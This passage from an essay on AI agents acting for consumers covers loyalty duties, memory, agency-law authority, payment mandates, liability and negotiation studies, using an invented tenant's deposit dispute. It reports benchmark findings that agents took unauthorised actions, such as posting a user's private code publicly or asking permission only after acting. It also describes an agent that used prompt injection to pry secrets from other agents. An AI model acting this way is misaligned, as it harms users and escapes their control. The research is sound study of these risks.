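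One proposed remedy is a duty of loyalty, which human agents commonly owe under agency law. It forbids them from secretly working for the other side or taking a hidden commission. Since software can't owe a legal duty, the provider would owe it instead. A strict version would ban payments that affect the agent's choices, while a weaker one would allow them if the user knowingly agreed to them. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* raises the question of how to keep agents loyal to users rather than advertisers or affiliates, and the organisation is studying loyal agents with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

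The weaker version may not protect non-experts much. People tend to click through notices, and a tenant who doesn't know what a court claim normally costs can't tell whether a commission has distorted the advice. A ban is simpler to understand, but providers would have to charge users more or find the money elsewhere, which could leave people with little money unable to afford good agents.

Enforcing either version requires evidence that a payment changed the agent's choice. One way to get it is to give the agent the same errand twice and change only the sponsorship. ABxLab, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, already works much like this. It intercepts a web page before the agent sees it and alters a detail such as a price or a rating. Its developers have used it in over 80,000 experiments with 17 agents. A regulator could test whether an agent secretly favors sponsors in the same way, if it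 had access to the product people actually use.

A duty of loyalty also wouldn't stop the leak that Alavi and Nozari found. Their buyer's agent had no conflict of interest, and it revealed the buyer's budget by representing the buyer faithfully.

### Learning the person or asking again

Several companies now sell agents that keep working between conversations and remember their users. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue for a persistent agent that also represents a person's goals, values and limits across all their tasks. They point out that today's agents carry out tasks for people but leave them to explain each task, clear up ambiguities and check the result.

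Their best example is a work trip that clashes with a parent-teacher meeting the user promised weeks ago to attend. An agent with information only about the trip would book it. One with the promise in its memory could look for a later flight, and ask the user what to do if neither date could move. Asking the user about the flight probably wouldn't reveal the conflict, because the user has forgotten the meeting.

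Memory can also make answers more specific. On a page about ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI criticises an answer about underwater camera flashes for explaining the general compatibility rules but leaving users to check their own equipment. A model that remembered the user's camera could check compatibility for them.

Wu and colleagues propose a score for such agents, the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP.

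*U* is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1. *P* is the burden of supervising it, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. Suppose λ is 1. One agent asks the invented tenant several questions, giving *U* = 0.7 and *P* = 0.2. Another relies on memory and asks almost nothing, giving *U* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.05. Subtracting *P* from *U* gives 0.50 for the first agent and 0.55 for the second, so the agent that relies on memory scores higher.

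That comparison is only as reliable as its measure of value, which Wu and colleagues suggest could include how useful the agent seems to the user. A tenant who gets $1,200 and doesn't yet know that they have lost the reference will give a high rating to an agent that guessed instead of asking. The tenant notices the burden of answering questions immediately, but may not discover the harm from a wrong guess for months, if ever.

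Wu and colleagues acknowledge that current memory systems fall short because their coverage is incomplete, preferences depend on context, and people behave inconsistently. They hope to solve this by modelling how a person makes decisions instead of storing separate facts, but that is still a research goal.

A persistent agent can also learn from its own guesses. If it settles for $900 and the tenant doesn't complain, it may record that the tenant likes quick settlements and later treat that as evidence about the tenant, even though the agent made the choice. This is especially likely with wishes that people form only when asked, because the tenant may have had no view of their own to compare with the agent's.

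Asking the user again avoids most of these problems, but it takes the user's time, and a user can answer carelessly as easily as an agent can misread an old answer. Users also reasonably expect an agent to remember some things, such as a nut allergy, so they don't have to repeat them before every grocery order.

How well an agent can fill gaps from memory probably depends most on how often the task comes up. Someone who orders groceries every week gives the agent plenty of evidence, sees its mistakes within days and can easily correct them. Disputes over a rental deposit are rare, so even an agent that has worked for a tenant for years may have no record of one. It would have to extrapolate from less similar cases, such as airline refunds, and the tenant could lose a flat if it got this wrong. The case for using memory is therefore strong for routine errands and for facts such as addresses,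 allergies and promises, but much weaker for rare, high-stakes decisions, where non-experts most need help.

An agent can still use its memory in those cases if it first shows the tenant what it remembers. It might say, "Last year you took a partial refund from an airline. Would you take less than $1,200 here to get the money sooner?" This may nudge the tenant towards settling, but it also gives them a chance to explain that they took the partial refund because the airline's form offered no other option.

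## Setting limits on what the agent may do

People often want a result but object to some of the ways of reaching it, so an agent has to work out what it may do as well as what the user wants. The instruction "get my deposit back from my landlord" specifies only the result. The hypothetical tenant who gave it wants $1,200 but has not agreed to a lawsuit, a bluff about a lawsuit or a message to the landlord's employer, though any of these might bring the money sooner.

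### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent's authority depends on what the principal, the person the agent acts for, has said or done. The *Restatement* summarizes US agency law, and courts often follow it.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on how the principal has behaved towards it. If a tenant writes "you may email my landlord", the agent has actual authority to do so.

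Implied authority is the unstated part of actual authority, covering steps that the job needs or that normally go with it. "Get my deposit back" surely implies permission to read the lease and send a polite request. It is harder to argue that it implies permission to file a court claim, which costs money and starts a legal dispute in the tenant's name. Most human helpers would check first. Implied authority also depends on what the agent knows. Once it has read that the tenant needs a reference, it can no longer reasonably believe that the tenant would welcome a threat.

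Apparent authority depends on what the tenant's conduct leads the landlord to reasonably believe. Suppose the tenant tells her, "My assistant is handling this, so please deal with it directly," but privately tells the agent to accept nothing without asking. If the agent accepts $900 anyway, the landlord may be able to hold the tenant to the deal because she never heard about the limit. The tenant could prevent this by writing "Only I can accept an offer" in the first letter.

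These rules fit software imperfectly. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the tenant's agent is not legally an agent. The concepts are still a good guide to what a careful agent should do, and they matter again when deciding who has to pay for a mistake.

### How often agents go too far

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents stay within their authority when nothing forces them to. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, appeared in October 2026. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, healthcare and law, and are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized.

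Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. In one task, a programmer asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it first exceeds its authority by posting the programmer's sensitive code on the forum from the programmer's own account.

The test environment made it technically possible for agents to take the forbidden actions, but every task could be completed without them. Four models attempted each of the 286 tasks once at every combination of two reasoning effort levels and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped their limits in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness (26.6%).

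| Comparison | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from overstepping | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure to overstep | Malicious text: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but high effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance.

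More surprisingly, agents resisted malicious text, such as planted commands and forged approvals, better than they resisted everyday temptations, such as a shortcut that was quicker than the permitted route or an old instruction that no longer applied. A tenant is far more likely to encounter these temptations than a forged approval. For example, an agent that the tenant once told to be ruthless with a phone company might be ruthless again in a later task where that instruction doesn't apply.

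Finishing the job was no sign of good behaviour either. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. This seems too strong, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each. Agents probably overstep less often on ordinary errands. But the benchmark counts only the actions on its list, so it misses other ways of overstepping. Its boundaries can also be debatable. One user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought this went too far, but the AI judge didn't.

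### Why asking may not be the cause

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped about a third less often. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of life. However, the experiment can't establish that asking caused the difference, so it isn't enough to conclude that agents should ask more.

The agents chose when to ask. They may have asked more in tasks where the boundary was easy to notice, and an agent that notices a boundary is less likely to cross it whether or not it asks. The adjustment did not account for how noticeable the boundary was.

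The timing of contact also makes it harder to draw a causal conclusion. Agents both overstepped and contacted the user in 313 runs. In 214 of these (68.4%), they made contact only after they had first overstepped, so the user's answer could not have prevented that first overstep. These late questions make the group that asked look worse, so asking early might help more than it appears to from the raw figures.

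Finally, another language model played the user, with instructions to refuse anything outside the original request. Real people are less strict. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, people who had set standing rules approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. A better test would use real people and require the agent to ask them before acting in randomly chosen runs.

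### Regretting a job done well

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people feel when an agent acts without checking with them first. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each of five tasks on scales from 1 to 5.

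| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a person accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had gotten approval before acting.

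In a milder case, eight students in the scheduling task were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. The schedule was harmless, but one student complained that the agent had not mentioned the file.

The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, since a wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet students felt little need for approval. The agent only named a file, which they could check before submitting anything. The email, however, went to someone else, and nobody could take it back. Pochampally and colleagues do not claim that irreversibility alone explains why students felt more need for approval with the email, because the two tasks also differed in other ways.

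The evidence for regret over *good* work is also a little weaker than the name suggests. The email had the lowest success score of the five, so some of the unease may have been about its content. The participants were few and technically trained, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a retired person with no computing background would react.

One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case they wanted to add or remove something. In agency law, the agent probably acted within its actual authority, but the student had agreed to the email before reading it. A tenant who says "write to her and sort it out" may feel the same on reading the letter afterwards. A good agent should therefore sometimes ask even when it already has permission.

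### Limits a layperson can set

As with template fields, a limit enforced by the software is safer than one written in the instruction, because it holds whatever the model outputs. Several of these limits are simple enough for people who know nothing about AI to use.

| Limit | How the invented tenant might use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $50 in total for the whole dispute | A threatening letter, which costs nothing to send |
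| Allowed recipients | The agent may write only to the landlord | A bad letter to the landlord |
| Draft-only mode | The agent writes letters but cannot send them | Mistakes the tenant doesn't spot in the draft |
| Approval before irreversible steps | The tenant confirms any offer, payment or court filing | Anything the software wrongly treats as reversible |
| Expiry date | Access to email ends after 60 days | Damage done on day one |

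The cap needs to apply to the total, or the two $30 purchases in the earlier example would both get through.

Draft-only mode is probably the best starting point for a dispute. The agent still does the tedious work of finding the lease, looking up the law and writing the letter, and the tenant sends each letter with one click. It suits groceries less well, since someone who has to place every order may see little point in having an agent.

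An expiry date on an agent's access helps when people forget what they have allowed. A tenant who connects an agent to their email in March may not remember in October that it can still send messages. If the access expires automatically, the tenant doesn't have to remember to revoke it.

### How a signed mandate records an intention

Payment companies are trying to turn such limits into records that a shop or bank can check. Google announced the best-known scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Its basic record is a mandate, a signed digital document that can't be altered without detection. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

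When the user is present, they approve the finished basket, much as they would in an ordinary online shop. The harder case is a purchase in the user's absence, such as "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly these steps:

1. The agent turns the request into "open" mandates, which list conditions instead of a particular purchase. It has to repeat back to the user what it thinks they want.
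2. A trusted screen shows the conditions. Ordinary code has to run this screen, with no language model involved, so that a confused or hijacked agent cannot change what the user sees.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted screen signs the mandates. They name this agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them.
4. The user leaves. When the agent finds a suitable pair, the shop signs the basket, which fixes its contents and price.
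5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. A cryptographic fingerprint of the basket ties them to it.
6. The service that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's conditions, and the shop checks the basket. If either check fails, the purchase stops. If the shop is unsure what the user wanted, it can call them back to decide.
7. The shop and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

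The check in step 6 is the main improvement over an instruction in a chat. Even if the agent badly misreads its conditions, a shop and card service that follow the protocol will reject a purchase that breaks them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate in the documentation lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition shoes from one shop for up to $200, and it expires after an hour.

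### What a mandate cannot express

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set on payments: the amount, the total budget, who may receive the money, which card and payment service the agent may use, the dates, how often the agent may pay, and which checkout mandate the payment belongs to. A checkout mandate adds lists of permitted shops and acceptable items. A budget across repeated payments would block the tenant's second $30 purchase.

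None of these standard conditions can express a reason or a trade-off. In an example from the protocol's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A field can hold the $1,000 limit but not "close to the main stage", so the agent has to translate that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user has to notice if the list is wrong. Developers can define new conditions that software can check, such as "rows 1 to 20", but it is hard to imagine one for "don't sour things with my landlord".

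The protocol also covers only purchases. Wagman (2026) describes this gap in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Most of what could go wrong for the tenant doesn't involve a purchase. The agent could threaten to sue without a payment mandate, and it could accept $900 without one because the tenant would be receiving the money.

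AP2's stated principle is "verifiable intent, not inferred action". The signature verifies something narrower than intent in the ordinary sense. The agent writes the conditions using whatever method its developer chose, which the protocol does not cover. If the agent misunderstands the user and the user approves the summary without reading it closely, the resulting record is valid but doesn't match what the user wanted. This may happen often, since people in the capture-the-flag study described earlier tended to approve rules that someone else had written, including bad ones.

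### How far the schemes have got

AP2 is now at version 0.2, and its developers have handed further standardization to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passwordless login. On July 28, 2026, Lumar, a company that tracks such protocols, still classed AP2 as in early pilots and could not verify any outside deployment. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still needed standards for verifying what a person had authorized.

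Card companies are working on something similar through EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo's proposed "Intent Services" would let shops, banks and card networks check before, during and after a purchase what the consumer had authorized. EMVCo has released the framework as a draft for comment.

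Amazon already offers a tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product when the price falls far enough. But most consumers are still cautious about letting an agent pay. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 56% said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

### Approvals that people will read

An agent could avoid most unauthorized actions by asking before every step, but people stop reading messages that nearly always deserve a "yes". In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a consent box shown to about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. People accepted more readily when the box looked like a software licence. The researchers concluded that years of licence agreements had taught people to click through. Similarly, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only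 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it.

In Yan's study, however, people who approved or rejected each action blocked more of the unrequested ones than people who had set rules in advance. But the sessions were short, and the participants knew they were in a study. Someone who has used an agent every day for a year is likely to be much less alert.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. An approval is worth having if

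*p* × *L* × *q* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the person would object to the step, *L* is the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it, *q* is the chance that they read the request carefully enough to object, and *c* is the cost of interrupting them.

Suppose the invented tenant's agent takes 30 steps. Three are serious, and all these numbers are invented too:

| Step | Chance the tenant would object | Loss if it went ahead | Expected loss |
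|---|---|---|---|
| Send a firm letter | 10% | $300 | $30 |
| Accept an offer | 20% | $200 | $40 |
| File a court claim | 30% | $400 | $120 |

The other 27 steps, such as opening the lease, each carry a 1% chance of a $2 loss, for a total expected loss of 54 cents. If the agent asks only about the three serious steps and the tenant reads 80% of requests properly, the approvals prevent 0.8 × $190 = $152 of expected loss. If it asks about all 30 and the tenant reads only 30% of them properly, the approvals prevent about $57. The 27 extra requests could prevent at most 54 cents of expected loss, and they remove most of the protection on the serious steps.

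An agent should read, search and draft without asking, but ask before it sends, pays, accepts, files or deletes anything, or shares private information. The students' answers support this. If a step is harmless but unexpected, as with the saved schedule, logging it is enough.

The wording of the request also matters. If the agent asks only "Continue?", the tenant can't see what they might object to. A better request would show the whole letter and its recipient, and add, "This mentions court, which could affect your reference." Pochampally and colleagues recommend showing a preview after the agent prepares an action and before it carries it out. They also warn that people who face too many permission settings may fall back on ones that allow too much or too little, so sensible defaults matter more than a long list of options.

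A delay can replace some approvals. If the software holds each letter for an hour before sending it, the tenant can cancel a mistaken letter without having to approve every letter. This helps only if the tenant checks their phone within the hour.

A check built into the email or payment tool is probably more dependable than letting the model decide when to stop, because agents in AuthorizationBench often asked for permission only after overstepping. The tool can hold back every outgoing email, including those the agent would have sent without asking.

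### Who pays when an agent goes too far

Under fairly settled law, a deal that a human agent makes outside their authority generally does not bind the principal, unless the other side reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority or the principal later approved the deal. A principal who loses money on such a deal can claim it from the agent.

A tenant can't recover money from software, and if the law treats the software as the tenant's instrument, its mistakes may count as the tenant's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A landlord who had accepted the agent's $900 offer might similarly argue that the tenant was responsible for it. The tenant could try to claim the difference from the company that provided the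 agent, but success would depend on the company's terms of service and local consumer law.

For card payments in the United States, federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. A use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. The tenant would have trouble meeting that test after giving the agent the card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder liable because he had allowed the associate to use the card. The case is old, local and about a human borrower, but it raises the concern that a spending limit typed into a chat might not protect a cardholder either.

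When a customer gives someone access to their account, US rules generally treat that person's debit card payments and bank transfers as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise. A customer who wants to stop an agent from paying should therefore tell the bank as well as the agent.

According to *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, several large banks warn that customers may have to bear the cost when an AI they authorized to buy things misunderstands them. Customers still have the ordinary right to dispute billing errors, but it helps much less when an agent orders the wrong shoes than when a shop sends the wrong ones.

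How the rules apply to agents that exceed a limit remains unsettled. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability to consumers as a wide-open question, and in October, Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) called consumers' legal protections murky. The European Union's new product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly cover software. They compensate for harms such as injury and property damage, but not for purely financial losses such as a bad settlement.

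Deciding who pays when an agent overspends is difficult partly because a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). A signed mandate would provide the missing record. If a $250 payment went through under a $200 mandate, the records would show that the service holding the user's card details had let through a payment it should have rejected. However, AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are handled, so the mandate would help to show what went wrong without settling who refunds the $50.

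The same record could count against the user. If the agent wrote the wrong shoes into the mandate and the user approved it, the shop would have signed proof that it delivered what the user ordered.

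## Representing a person in a negotiation

A spending limit works well in a shop with fixed prices. Haggling is harder to prepare for, because the person or agent on the other side wants the opposite result and reacts to whatever the user's agent says. For example, an agent negotiating for a tenant has to know what it may tell the landlord as well as what the tenant wants.

An agent negotiating for a tenant needs to know the tenant's goal, the worst deal the tenant would accept (the walk-away point), which terms matter most, how to conduct itself, and what to keep private.

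| What the agent carries | The invented tenant's version | Should the landlord hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | $1,200 | Yes |
| Walk-away point | $900, if it comes within two weeks | No |
| Priorities | The reference, then speed, then the last $300 | Only in part |
| Manner | Polite, no threats | She will see it in the letters |
| Private facts | Rent is due on Friday and the account is nearly empty | No |

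Disclosing the tenant's priorities could help or hurt the tenant. Telling the landlord that speed matters might help, since she may easily be able to pay this week, but it also hints that the tenant is short of money. If the landlord learns how much the reference matters, she could offer a glowing one in return for keeping part of the deposit.

### What "$900 would do" costs

Suppose the landlord doesn't know the tenant's walk-away point and thinks it is equally likely to be $900 or $1,100. If the tenant refuses her offer, she expects to return the full $1,200 and spend $150 worth of time arguing, for a total cost of $1,350. (These numbers are invented too.) She can make one of two offers:

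Offer $900: 0.5 × $900 + 0.5 × $1,350 = $1,125 expected cost.

Offer $1,100: $1,100, because the tenant accepts either way.

The second is cheaper, so she offers $1,100. But if the agent writes, "My client would like $1,200, but $900 would do," she offers $900 and the tenant loses $200.

A hint can cost the tenant as much as revealing the number itself. The landlord does better by offering $900 once she thinks the tenant is more than about 56% likely to accept. She started at 50%, so a remark about Friday's rent might raise her estimate enough.

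If the landlord is about to give up on a settlement because she thinks the tenant will never go below $1,200, disclosing a lower figure could save the deal. But the tenant can wait to reveal the figure and can't take it back after revealing it, so it makes sense to keep it private at first.

The agent can do this without lying, for example by saying "I'm asking for the full $1,200." If it falsely says "The tenant will not accept a cent less," the landlord may stop believing it when it accepts $1,000 a week later.

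### Whether an agent can keep a limit to itself

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other over real electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer's agent one of five budgets, from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price. They also instructed the buyer's agent, "Don't reveal your budget unless necessary."

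*Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes research in which a buyer's agent was told not to reveal its budget but did so when the seller's agent asked. If the instructions also said "unless necessary", the agent may have decided that a direct question made it necessary. Alavi and Nozari's shopping agents had to keep their number secret and did so fairly well. A tenant instructing an agent should probably leave out "unless necessary".

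An agent that knows the user's limit can also negotiate worse, even if it never reveals that limit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers' agents with high budgets compromised sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. According to Gilbert + Tobin, these agents paid about 10% more for the same products. Similarly, an agent that knows the tenant would take $900 might accept the first offer of $900.

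As a precaution, the tenant can give the agent the $1,200 target, leave out the $900, and have it bring back every offer. An agent can't reveal a number it was never given, even if a counterparty tries to trick it. MIT Sloan describes a negotiation competition between AI agents in which one of the most successful at claiming value tried to extract private information from its counterparts through prompt injection, meaning messages written to make another model follow the sender's commands. The drawback is that the tenant has to answer every offer, including ones far too low to consider.

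### One car, hundreds of playbooks

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) examines whether it matters who writes an agent's instructions when everyone wants the same thing. Each participant wrote two sets of instructions, called "strategic playbooks", for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one for buying the car and one for selling it.

The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal split $4,000 between them. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their own in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents won, so differences in taste or need shouldn't have affected the results.

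The results still varied a great deal depending on who wrote the agent's playbook. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers for market research, reports in its summary of the paper, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, that 299 people wrote playbooks, another 304 haggled with each other directly, and all the agents ran on the same model. These figures are second-hand, and eLLMo's product depends on the idea that instructions strongly shape what agents do.

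| What predicted how the agents divided the money | Share of the variation explained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which people wrote the two playbooks | About 73% | eLLMo's summary |
| The text, converted into numbers for analysis | 63% | The researchers' slides |
| The authors' measured characteristics | About 16.9% | The researchers' slides |

These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The last one includes factors such as demographics and personality, which the agents never saw. It is much smaller than the first, so knowing someone's age, gender and personality would help only slightly in predicting how well their agent would bargain.

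Imas and colleagues coined the term "machine fluency" for a person's ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their objective effectively. They found that this ability varied significantly between people and that individual characteristics partly predicted it. eLLMo uses the term for everything those characteristics did not explain, which seems too broad. Writing a good playbook for selling a car also takes some knowledge of haggling, and an experienced car dealer who had never used AI might have written a better one than a programmer.

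Some differences between people reversed when agents negotiated for them. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents didn't know who had written their instructions, so the difference presumably came from the text of the instructions.

eLLMo also reports that outcomes varied 16.5% more when agents bargained than when people bargained directly. About 35% of the human deals split the $4,000 evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. In *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting podcast interview, Imas explains that people often agree to split the difference, but agents did so only if told to. The tenant might assume that a fair compromise is acceptable, while the agent treats it as one option among many.

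Imas also suggests that wording matters so much because the parts of a prompt that aren't needed for the calculations can bring out a different character in the model. He describes the study as an existence proof and agrees with his interviewer that specialist bargaining agents could remove much of the variation. A tenant could then say what they want in plain words and leave the tactics to the agent.

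### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on things people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes and supplied the material for each agent's instructions. Nobody could intervene once the instructions were set.

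Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents advertised over 500 items in the company's chat system, haggled, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. One man received the exact model of snowboard he already owned, because his agent had inferred his taste but not that he didn't need a second one.

Anthropic ran three copies of the market at the same time as the real one, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This random assignment makes it possible to measure the advantage of having the stronger model.

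For the same item, an Opus agent earned a seller $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and saved a buyer $2.45 more. Each gain was roughly an eighth of the average item price of $20.05. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic could compare prices only for items that sold, so some of the price advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

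The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Unequal agents matter for inequality partly because a difference of two or three dollars on a second-hand item is hard to spot, and real users wouldn't have another model's result to compare.

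Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who wanted a hard bargainer didn't pay significantly less either.

### The model or the instructions

Imas and colleagues found that outcomes depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered, but that instructions to be tough didn't seem to. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things.

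Imas and colleagues kept the model the same and compared full sets of instructions. Anthropic varied the model and looked at one feature of the instructions, whether they asked for aggressive bargaining. To measure the model's effect, it compared the same items or people across markets, where the rest of the instructions stayed the same. This isolates the model's effect well, but it can't show how much the instructions mattered as a whole.

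Adjusting for asking prices removes another part of the effect of sellers' instructions, because an asking price can itself be an instruction. "Start at $80" is probably more useful to an agent than "be tough". The sellers with higher asking prices may simply have owned better things, but some of the $6 could also have come from asking for more.

The result for hard bargaining is also imprecise. Anthropic estimates that buyers who asked for it paid $0.56 more. That estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. So Project Deal is good evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't establish that asking for a tough bargainer is useless.

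According to slides by Imas and colleagues, better models made "not much of a difference" to their results. But if both agents got a better model, their improvements could have cancelled out, because they would still have had the same $4,000 to divide. Project Deal tested what happens when only one person gets a better model.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an equal match. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model altered it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was the seller. These models are all old now, but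 an advantage that comes from being stronger than the other side could persist as models improve.

Differences in what the studies measured may not explain everything. Several other explanations are plausible, though nobody has isolated any of them.

The first explanation is that Claude's interview may have made people's instructions more alike. Imas's participants had to come up with an opening offer, a pattern of concessions and a reply to an insulting bid. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone for items and prices, then handled the tactics itself. An interviewer can also ask a less fluent person about things they would have forgotten to write. This seems the most likely explanation, and it's easy to test by randomly assigning people to write a playbook or be interviewed. If it's right, the tenant would benefit more from an agent that asked good questions than from a course in prompt writing.

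The sample may also have affected the results. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered for an experiment with Claude. They probably have more practice instructing it than most people, which would make differences in machine fluency harder to see. They were also trading with colleagues, and one participant wanted to seem nice and avoid being thought "a haggler".

The difference in stakes explains less of the contrast between the two studies. The car was imaginary, and someone whose agents won half the money in both roles would have earned a $2 bonus. Project Deal involved real belongings, which should have made people more careful about their instructions. But the median item cost only $12, so there was less room for a tactic to change the price.

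Finally, models may have bargaining habits that a few words hardly change. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held some money and another asked for it. The choice of holder explained about half of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the choice of asker explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewording the appeal made no meaningful difference. Every holder was told to keep as much as possible, but a landlord's agent would probably have similar orders, and the tenant can't choose the landlord's model.

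Tone did matter in another competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with each other, and warm agents got significantly better results than cold ones, largely because they reached agreements. Jared Curhan, quoted by MIT Sloan, takes this as evidence that a machine's endless patience is not a reason to be ruthless with it. The result is an association, so it doesn't prove that adding "be warm" to a prompt would improve a particular deal, but it suggests that the tenant's wish for a polite letter need not cost them money.

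For now, the tenant should use the strongest model available and put more effort into setting the opening figure and the limits than into finding a more forceful synonym for "firm". The evidence for the advice about models is better, because Anthropic assigned them at random.

### Advice, coaching or full delegation

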